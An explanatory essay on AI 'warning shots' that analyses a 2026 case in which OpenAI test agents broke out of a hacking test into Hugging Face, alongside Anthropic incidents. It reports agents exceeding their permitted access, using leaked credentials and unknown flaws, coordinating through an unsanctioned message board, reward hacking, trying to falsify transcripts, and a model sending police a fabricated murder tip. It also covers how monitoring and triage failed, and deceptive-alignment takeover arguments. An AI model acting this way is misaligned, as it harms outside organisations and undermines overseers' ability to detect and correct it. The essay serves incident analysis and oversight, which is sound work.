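# AI warning shots and ambiguous incidents: how they are interpreted and how fast to respond

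## What a warning shot is and why incidents are hard to read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Informed people disagreed about whether the break-in was evidence of dangerous AI, impressive AI or a careless company.

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. When an agent does something alarming, people who work on AI risk often ask whether it was a "warning shot", meaning an incident short of catastrophe that gives evidence of a larger danger while there is still time to act. OpenAI used the phrase about its own agents in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

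Others read the event differently. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) sorts the early reactions into three interpretations. Admirers of the technology, including the head of Hugging Face, marvelled that the models could do this unaided. People worried about human extinction agreed that the models were very capable but found this alarming, and one nonprofit renewed its call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Security engineers mostly blamed OpenAI, which had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. Klonick sides with the engineers, as does Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering for OpenAI. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf called talk of the models' autonomy or intent a convenient way for the company to escape responsibility. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026)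 reports that several experts found the severity hard to judge in the first days because the public had so few details.

Missing facts explain part of this. The rest comes from people using the same words for different things, or answering different questions without noticing.

### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its developer or user allowed. The harm can be small. Anthropic (2026), a large AI developer, describes an autonomous agent that submitted a code change to the software library matplotlib. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

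A near miss is an incident that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose an agent wipes a hospital's prescription records, and nobody is hurt only because a technician happened to copy them an hour earlier.

Two further terms divide incidents by what the system understood. Misalignment here means knowingly acting against what the developer or user wants, though many writers use the word more loosely for any gap between a system's aims and people's. A mistake means causing harm without realising it, through confusion or lack of ability. An agent that deletes a customer's photographs because it thought the folder was a duplicate has made a mistake. If it had understood an instruction to leave the folder alone and deleted the photographs anyway to free up space for its task, that would be misalignment.

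A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause serious harm, whether or not the system is inclined to use it that way. For example, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws has a dangerous capability, even if it has only used that skill to help people fix their programs.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI illustrates it with an old, harmless case in which a game-playing agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. The Hugging Face break-in grew out of the same tendency, since the agents were looking for ways to cheat on their test. Reward hacking can be either a mistake or misalignment, because current language models often know what their designers want, while the boat-racing agent had no idea.

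To classify an incident, investigators rely heavily on transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did during a task. Transcripts often include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. One agent in the July incident wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", and then wrote, "Yet goal solution." In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on an AI model to read them. They concluded that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and joined in anyway, which counts as misalignment under the definition above.

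Some chains of thought are less clear. During training, another OpenAI agent was tasked with recreating a software package. It broke through its testing interface, copied the original, and wrote, "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The definition requires a yes-or-no judgment about whether the agent knew its developers would object, but from this record we can't tell whether it knew or only wondered for a moment.

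### Broad and narrow warning shots

The term "warning shot" has several meanings, and AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* describes two. In the broad sense, a warning shot is any event caused by AI that makes people worried. The narrow sense covers only disasters on the scale of mass death. If a system tries to break out of its safeguards and its operators catch it before it does any harm, the incident is a warning shot only in the broad sense.

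The research group AI Impacts quotes a narrow definition of a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. In the same scheme, a "warning sign" is any event that increases concern, and a "fire alarm" is something that lets everyone know that everyone else also thinks it is time to act.

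Another way to narrow the term is to measure the change in opinion instead of the damage. In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place. He was looking for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were then sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. A commenter objected that this was a very high bar, which COVID-19 would probably not clear for pandemics and perhaps no event would ever clear for any existential risk. A later proposal on LessWrong is at least as demanding. It defines a "convincing" warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development.

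These tests are useful for planning a political campaign, but they are awkward as definitions. If an event is a warning only when people heed it, a society that ignores every sign of danger has never had a warning. The tests also conflate how strong the evidence is with how persuasive it is, even though a parliament can be frightened by a false alarm and overlook a revealing failure recorded in a log file. The definition at the start of this section depends only on the evidence and the time left to act, so people can debate whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies without first measuring how the public reacted.

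Some participants in the LessWrong debate would also exclude laboratory findings and count only obvious, real-world harm from a model already in use. The July incident is hard to classify this way because it began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI never meant to release, but its victim was a real company.

### The argument that no clear warning will come

Much depends on whether there will be any warning shots, at least for the kind of danger that worries people most. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, another LessWrong post, started a long argument over the claim that there probably won't be one for "deceptive alignment", in which a system has its own aims but behaves well in training because it understands that its developers would change it if it behaved badly. The argument for the claim is that if training fails to catch the deception, many copies of the system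 could later turn against their operators at the same time, leaving no second chance.

Kokotajlo thought there was only a very narrow range of ability between a system too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail if it tried to take over. A system inside that range would probably wait, because it would realise that an attempt could fail.

An AI system that hides its intentions until it can seize power is usually compared to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined and the captain is unpopular enough, so the captain may see nothing until the day it happens. None of the sailors suddenly becomes more skilful, which suggests that AI systems could stay quiet in the same way without a sudden jump in ability. An early objection held that such a jump was necessary, from systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can coordinate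 a takeover. But the outcome depends on the order in which a system develops three abilities: seizing power, deceiving people, and judging whether it is strong enough to seize power. All three can grow smoothly. If deception and judgement mature first, the system makes no attempt until one would work, so the first attempt anyone sees succeeds.

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also concludes that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system than the ones the book is about. People can therefore always blame the disaster on the system's weakness. For example, if a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a bioweapon, AI companies could reply that the model was too dumb to notice the trick and that the solution is a smarter model.

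### The reply, and how both have fared

The reply is that less capable or less careful systems will misbehave visibly first. The commenter who thought Kokotajlo's bar too high expected AI employees to embezzle funds, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert. Such events would be rare as a share of all AI use, but occasionally one would attract wide public attention. The commenter saw perhaps a 10–20% chance that AI systems would instead all want to take over the world, and that the only frightening thing anyone could observe would be a failed attempt.

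Another participant in the debate put rough odds on different grades of warning, assuming no sudden jump in ability and no solution to the underlying problem by the time systems could do each kind of damage. The participant gave 90% to conduct comparable to a crime such as embezzlement, 60% to a major destructive act that would be huge news, and 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world, with little confidence in the last figure. Kokotajlo allowed about 5% for a system that gambles on a tiny chance of success because it has little to gain by waiting. These are guesses, but they show that the two sides were closer than they sounded. Both expected visible misbehaviour, and they differed mainly over whether it would change minds.

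METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This second finding is less reassuring than it may seem, because we would expect it equally if no current system aims to gain power or if some do and are waiting to act.

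The July incident fits the mutiny argument less well, at least for present systems, because the argument assumes that AIs have good judgement. OpenAI found that many agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, trying to satisfy a check that was not in OpenAI's version of the test, and gained no points by doing so. Systems that misunderstood their own test this badly would probably also misjudge their chances in a mutiny. The agents also did not hide their behaviour well. Wijk and colleagues report that they worked hard on ways to falsify their transcripts, but in the cases examined the stated purpose was always to fool an automated scorer, and the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their chains of thought.

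Developers also retrain and replace models frequently, so a system that waits for a better opportunity to act may no longer exist when one comes. This gives it a reason to act early, even if clumsily, unless it expects its successors to share its aims.

This is consistent with the mutiny argument, which is about later and more careful systems. The commenter who expected AI employees to embezzle also thought people would most likely eliminate the visible failures gradually and be left with patient, treacherous systems. The earlier failures would then serve as a warning only to the extent that people were willing to generalise from them. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly complains that developers now retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without ever finding out what caused it. If that is right, the two positions describe successive stages, first a run of crude failures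 and then a quiet period. During the quiet period, it would be very hard to tell from the outside whether the systems were safe.

So it seems unwise to wait for an unmistakable warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, partly because of doubts about whether society would respond. The available evidence consists of incidents like the one in July, which are messy and open to argument, and interpreting them well matters a lot.

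### Three questions about one act

For any incident, it helps to ask separately what the system can do, what it is inclined to do, and whether the safeguards failed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes much the same division into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards).

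On this view, Klonick's three stories could all be right at once. The admirers were talking about capability, the people worried about extinction about capability and inclination together, and the security engineers about safeguards. Khlaaf's position is different, because she denies that there was any intent that needs explaining. Her case on safeguards is strong. As she pointed out to Booth, an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. But the transcripts count against her on intent, at least if intent only means going ahead with something one has just described as unauthorised.

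An invented example shows how the same act can have very different explanations. A firm asks an agent to speed up its slow nightly payroll run. In the morning the run is fast, and logging of the agent's commands is off. The transcript might show any of the following.

| What happened | What the system can do | What it is inclined to do | Did the safeguards fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent took the logging program for a leftover and stopped it to free memory. | Nothing unusual | No sign of misalignment; a mistake | Yes. The agent's account should not have had the power to stop the log. |
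| The agent read the rule that the log must stay on, then stopped it to hide a forbidden shortcut. | Nothing unusual | Misaligned | Yes, for the same reason |
| The agent knew the rule and its account lacked the power, so it found an unknown flaw in the system and used it. | A dangerous capability | Misaligned | Yes, though they were sound by ordinary standards |
| The firm was running a test, and its instructions told the agent to shut down anything that slowed the run. | Nothing unusual | Unclear; it may simply have obeyed | Hard to say, because the test was badly built |

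The right remedy depends on the explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar case, in which a model deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough, and a company that assumes sabotage may shut down a useful system over a badly set permission. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, so the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

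OpenAI first understood the July break-in mainly as a security issue, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, and only later as the work of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

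## How incidents are noticed and reported upward

Before OpenAI could decide whether the July break-in was a security failure or a case of misalignment, somebody had to notice it and tell a person with the authority to act. In the usual process, a monitoring tool or an employee spots an anomaly, which becomes an alert if it looks worrying enough. On-call staff then triage the alert, making a quick first judgment about how serious it is and who should deal with it. Serious cases go to the company's leaders, who decide whether to stop the activity and whom to tell outside the company.

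OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble from late May onwards, and twice they investigated and understood much of what they found. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The report is a company's account of its own failures, but it is detailed and in places unflattering.

### Agents start leaving messages

In the spring of 2026, many of the agents OpenAI was training did not have open access to the internet. They could download software packages from an internal server, one of the few things they could reach outside their own workspace. OpenAI had mistakenly given some of them tasks that required files they could not get.

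On 8 May, an agent with one of these impossible tasks tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that some other agent might have it and left a note on the server asking for it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the server. Around that date, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of internet access that broke the rules. This is the earliest human sighting in OpenAI's chronology. It is unclear whom the team told, but almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board.

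Also on 26 May, agents in a separate research project found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) describes agents hijacking user accounts and looking for vulnerabilities in the site as early as May. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting its agents' activity that day to the July intrusion.

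### An alert that staff investigated and let pass

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package server. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

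The responders failed more in judgment than in detection. They do not seem to have found the administrator access that the agents had gained the day before, but they knew which test was responsible and that the agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them. One plausible explanation is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack things, so a hacking alert from an ExploitGym run can look like normal test activity.

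The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their traffic brought the server down. Another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with other signs that the agents had taken over the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and closed the route the agents had used. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

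By ordinary computer security standards, this was a competent response, but it repaired only the server and the agents' access to it, not the models. Some of the agents that resumed work ran on an internal research model that had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet were available. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server. By that afternoon, agents running on the research model had set up a new message board using a different method.

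### The intrusion and its discovery

Over the next few days, agents combined leaked credentials with previously unknown software flaws to get from OpenAI's test environment into Hugging Face's live systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the worker systems that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator control of one cluster of machines, took working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company for storage and broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

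Hugging Face was the first to notice that it had been hacked. It announced the hack on 16 July and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), blamed unknown AI models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By then, some OpenAI responders had known for 12 days that agents had taken over an internal server, and another team had seen agents on the internet in May. Nobody seems to have connected these facts with the news from Hugging Face.

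OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's network. Agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code left behind by the earlier intruders and used them to get back in. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

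On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after its own break-in. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible for the break-in, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July and stopped all training of the research model four days later.

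### Where the time went

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | The intrusion begins (11 July) | About 46 |
| On-call staff let the test run (27 June) | Responders find that agents control the server (5 July) | 8 |
| On-call staff let the test run (27 June) | The intrusion begins (11 July) | 14 |
| OpenAI restarts its tests (7 July) | The intrusion begins (11 July) | 4 |
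| The intrusion begins (11 July) | Hugging Face announces it (16 July) | 5 |
| The intrusion begins (11 July) | OpenAI's own alert (19 July) | 8 |
| Hugging Face announces it (16 July) | OpenAI links it to its own agents (20 July) | 4 |
| OpenAI makes the link (20 July) | OpenAI tells the public (21 July) | 1 |

About 56 days passed between the first sighting by staff and the public statement. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face only about a day after linking it to its own agents. Nearly all the delay came earlier, when people who had pieces of the story did not pass them on or did not see what they meant. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

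Stopping the test on 27 June might have prevented the intrusion, but OpenAI did stop the test on 5 July, with better evidence, and the intrusion began six days later anyway. If staff had halted the run in June, patched the server and restarted, they might only have changed the date of the intrusion. To do better, somebody had to ask why the agents kept trying to get out, and whether the same models should go back to work before anyone knew why.

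The public also learned of the earlier signals in stages. OpenAI published its full account 36 days after its first statement, and the public learned of some employee warnings only through the press.

### Warnings from employees

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (New York Times, 29 September 2026) reports that, months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They worried about both measuring what the models could do and keeping them secure. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures.

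The reporters saw the messages, so the warning is well documented. The claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on the accounts of employees who were not authorised to speak publicly. But OpenAI's own findings suggest the employees were right about the monitoring. The company says its checks on models' chains of thought had focused more on internal coding work than on research runs like the ones in July. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

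*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story, includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company takes every security report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He conceded that OpenAI needs to improve its security work faster, and said it had slowed some of its research. According to employees, president Greg Brockman and head of information security Dane Stuckey make many of the daily security decisions, and chief executive Sam Altman is not closely involved.

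Outside security researchers told The New York Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of serious bugs, although Pusateri said the company acts on such reports immediately. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that internal complaints about security began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

Staff also need to believe that they can raise a concern without losing their jobs. In October, three former employees told NPR that OpenAI had fired them on pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public evidence does not settle who is right, but even if OpenAI is, the dispute may make some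 of their former colleagues more hesitant to speak up.

### Anthropic and the false police tip

At Anthropic, the delay came earlier, in noticing the incidents. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts. It found that its Claude models had also got onto the internet and into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest cases dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for at least 84 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that three break-ins by Anthropic's models and a similar one by a Meta model all happened because Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, had wrongly left internet access open. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. If OpenAI's statement prompted the review, as the timing suggests, disclosure by one company can help another find incidents it has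 missed.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the incidents it had already reported. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) adds that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

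Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia police came forward. On 18 July, a Claude model had submitted a false tip through the department's website for unsolved murders. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and quotes part of the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields empty.

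The model's instructions did not clearly rule out sending the fake tip. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that they barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal details or making destructive submissions. An anonymous tip breaks none of the first four rules. Whether it breaks the last depends on what counts as destructive, though most people would see at once that inventing a witness in a murder case is wrong.

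Anthropic told the police about the false homicide tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reports that the company took more than two months to find out. If that is right, Anthropic took at least 62 days to notice the tip and then at most 19 days to tell the police.

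The AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police did little damage, partly by luck. It went to the department's spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*) and does not seem to have diverted any detectives. A more convincing message could have sent them after an innocent person.

The model sent the tip five days before Anthropic began its July review, but the review did not find it. One likely reason is that Anthropic was looking for something else. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of transcripts for cases where a model had escaped from a closed test environment or taken advantage of a badly configured one. Anthropic also built a classifier that watches for such attempts in real time, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. These are sensible measures against another incident like the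 one at Hugging Face, but they would probably not catch a model that is allowed on the web and fills in a form it should have left alone.

### Why triage fails

On-call staff normally judge one alert at a time, and each of the alerts at OpenAI had a plausible explanation. An agent that leaves odd notes on a server may just be struggling with a broken task. Scanning is roughly what one would expect during a hacking test, and a server takeover looks like a software flaw that engineers can patch. Together, the alerts showed that the agents kept trying to get past their limits and were getting better at it, but someone had to keep a record across separate training runs and tests to see this. Repetition can also make staff less watchful, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

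It is easy to judge the June decision too harshly. OpenAI says that cheating is common when it trains models, and that most of it is as mild as looking up answers on public websites. Staff who halted every run in which a model did something odd would halt a great many runs. Without knowing how many similar alerts they had rightly dismissed, we can't say how careless the decision was. But the frequency of mild cheating is a weaker excuse here than it would be for a vague alarm, because the responders had confirmed that the agents were using the server in ways nobody had intended.

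Security staff and alignment staff also look for different things. A security team wants to know who got in, how they did it, what they took and how to fix the vulnerability. An alignment team asks why the model did it and whether it would do it again by another route. For example, a security investigator would treat the agents' use of tokens on Hugging Face in May as unrelated to the July intrusion, because it came from a different project. An alignment researcher would see that OpenAI's agents had misused other people's credentials on the same website twice in seven weeks to get something their tasks seemed to need.

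The restart on 7 July makes sense only from a security perspective, because patching the server closed one route but could not remove what the models had learned. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that the agents had done so increasingly often as training went on. OpenAI has since accepted that both security and alignment expertise were necessary. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI now plans to name the teams that must take part in responding to a misalignment incident.

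Deadlines probably matter too, though the evidence is less direct. The executives' answer to the two employees shows that the release schedule outweighed at least one request for better monitoring, but not that anyone had a deadline in mind on 27 June. The research model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, although the company was testing a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same time. Even without a deadline, it may have been enough that stopping a test causes immediate disruption that colleagues will notice, while letting it run usually causes none that day.

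OpenAI's new rules try to reverse the default that applied in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. Automated monitors now read agents' chains of thought and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitors find something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff on duty cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

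The rule would probably have led to a pause after the June alert, since the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But it covers only the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still working out how to rate severity. The planned triggers include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which occurred in June. How well the rule works will depend heavily on how often the monitors go off. If they wake staff every night because an agent has looked up an answer on a public website, staff will probably start looking for reasons to call the alerts false positives.

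## How far an incident should change a belief

Once staff have confirmed that an alert is real, they still have to decide how much it should change their view of the model. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the answer from two inputs. One is the prior, meaning how probable an explanation seemed before the incident. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the incident is if the explanation is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest when written in odds:

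new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a harmful disposition, meaning an inclination to do damage that its developer would forbid. The model then deletes a colleague's files during a task. The investigator judges that a model with a harmful disposition is five times as likely to do this as a model without one. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 19 by five gives 5 to 19, which is 5 chances in 24, or about 21%. The investigator should be much more worried but still think that the model probably has no such disposition.

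The answer depends heavily on both inputs:

| Prior | Incident twice as likely | Five times as likely | Twenty times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% |

Two people can therefore read the same incident very differently without either being wrong. An engineer who starts at 1%, and who has seen many harmless models delete files by accident, might use a likelihood ratio of two and end at 2%. A colleague who starts at 20% and thinks such accidents are very rare might use a ratio of twenty and end at 83%. Comparing these inputs would help them more than arguing about whether the incident was "serious", because different facts bear on each input. The record of similar models bears on the prior, and the likelihood ratio depends partly on how often harmless models delete files.

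People often estimate only half of the likelihood ratio. They notice that a treacherous model would behave exactly like this but forget to ask how often an ordinary one would too. An explanation that applies equally to both kinds of model doesn't help tell them apart either. According to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, attributing its models' break-ins to a misconfigured test and saying they were not evidence of misaligned goals. But the misconfiguration only gave the models an opportunity to break in, as it would have for a model with bad aims. The ratio depends on what each kind of model would probably have done with that opportunity.

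### What a large search can show

Anyone who reads enough transcripts will eventually find something bad. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, someone who searches a million runs should find about ten cases, and someone who searches a hundred will almost certainly find none. Finding at least one case is therefore stronger evidence about the size of the search than about the model, and the rate of misbehavior is more informative.

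Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides real numbers. The July review that uncovered the company's three break-ins covered 141,006 test runs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the true rate must be either 1 or 10 incidents per 100,000 runs. The lower rate predicts 1.41 incidents in a search of this size, and the higher rate predicts 14.1. The Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing exactly k rare, independent events when the expected number is λ:

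P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. At the lower rate, the probability of exactly three incidents is 1.41³ × e^(−1.41) ÷ 6, or about 11%.

| Finding | Probability at 1 per 100,000 | Probability at 10 per 100,000 | Which rate the finding favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 76% | Almost 100% | The higher, by 1.3 to 1 |
| Exactly three | 11% | 0.035% | The lower, by about 325 to 1 |
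| Exactly six | 0.27% | 0.82% | The higher, by about 3 to 1 |

A headline reporting that a company found its models hacking real organisations gives readers only the information in the first row, which barely helps them tell the two rates apart. The exact count helps a great deal, as long as people agree on what to count.

The third row counts runs instead of incidents. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. Counting incidents favours the lower rate by 325 to 1, while counting runs favours the higher rate by about 3 to 1. Neither count fits the formula well, because it assumes that events are independent. The four runs shared a cause: the fictional company the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website.

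Searches can also miss incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked. It then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic's initial search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. When it widened the search, the total was four in 481 million, or less than 1 per 100 million. The wider search added a huge number of transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, in which the models had little chance to do anything similar, so the lower rate doesn't mean the models became thousands of times safer.

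The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate, 21%, is roughly 10,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search. The two counts don't cover quite the same behaviour, but most of the gap probably exists because the model had much more opportunity to take such actions in the Institute's test. For forecasting what a model will do with open internet access and a hard hacking task, these 43 runs are more useful than millions of runs without those conditions.

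### When several incidents are worth little more than one

If incidents are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three incidents with a ratio of five each have a combined ratio of 125, which would raise the probability of a harmful disposition from 5% to 87%. If the second and third incidents were certain to follow from the first, they would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 21%, where the first incident left it. Most real cases are somewhere in between. The correct ratio for each new incident is how much more likely it is under one explanation than the other, given the incidents already known. If that ratio is only 1.5 for the second incident, the probability rises from 21% to 28%.

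In the summer of 2026, several companies reported incidents within weeks of each other. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), described a "concerning convergence of behaviors" across the cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute, and raised the question of whether the leading developers had crossed a shared threshold of capability. They may have, but the cases had a lot in common besides the models' abilities. All of them arose in tests that asked a model to hack something, generally with the usual safeguards off. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests built by one contractor, and in each the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. If one such test went wrong, we should expect others like it to go wrong too, whatever the models' dispositions.

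Incidents are also dependent when the models involved share a training method. Suppose five models learned from the same flawed exercises, and all five now cheat. Their cheating is closer to one piece of evidence than to five, so it can't show that cheating is a general feature of advanced AI. But it is a reason to worry about a sixth model trained on the same exercises, even if nobody has caught that model cheating.

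A pattern across a few incidents may be due to chance. The incidents in Anthropic's first account involved three different models, and only the newest stopped after identifying its target as real. The company said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the newest model's run, the model usually carried on with the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

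### Evidence of ability and evidence of inclination

The same event can have very different likelihood ratios for different questions. For example, a model instructed to break into a computer during a test might find a previously unknown software flaw and use it on the wrong machine, which belongs to a real company.

One incident can nearly settle what a model can do but leave what it is inclined to do almost as uncertain as before. Some invented figures illustrate this. A model that can find unknown flaws might succeed one time in five, while a model without that ability might succeed by luck one time in 1,000. Success is then 200 times as likely if the model has the ability, which is enough to raise a 5% prior to 91%. A malicious model might attack the wrong machine in 30% of such tests, while an obedient model that misread its instructions might do so in 20%. The attack is then only 1.5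 times as likely if the model is malicious, so a 5% prior that it has a harmful disposition rises only to 7%.

OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to reach Hugging Face, which is strong evidence of a dangerous capability. Claude mostly got into its targets through weak passwords and other basic techniques, so those break-ins are much weaker evidence about the limits of its skill.

One success is often enough to show that a model has an ability. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, so investigators usually need to measure how often the model acts that way under varied conditions, or test why it did.

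### How nuclear regulators measure near misses

Nuclear regulators have a more developed way of learning from events that ended harmlessly. In 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme for accident precursor analysis, which estimates how likely a given near miss was to lead to severe damage to the reactor core.

Analysts start with a model of the nuclear plant that lists the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage, with a probability for each failure. They then mark whatever failed in the real event as failed, leave everything that worked at its normal chance of failing, and recalculate. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the power grid and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The second generator works, and nothing else goes wrong. In this simplified example, core damage would have required the second generator to fail (1 chance in 50), a separate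 cooling pump to fail (1 in 20) and engineers to restore power too late (1 in 10). Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage.

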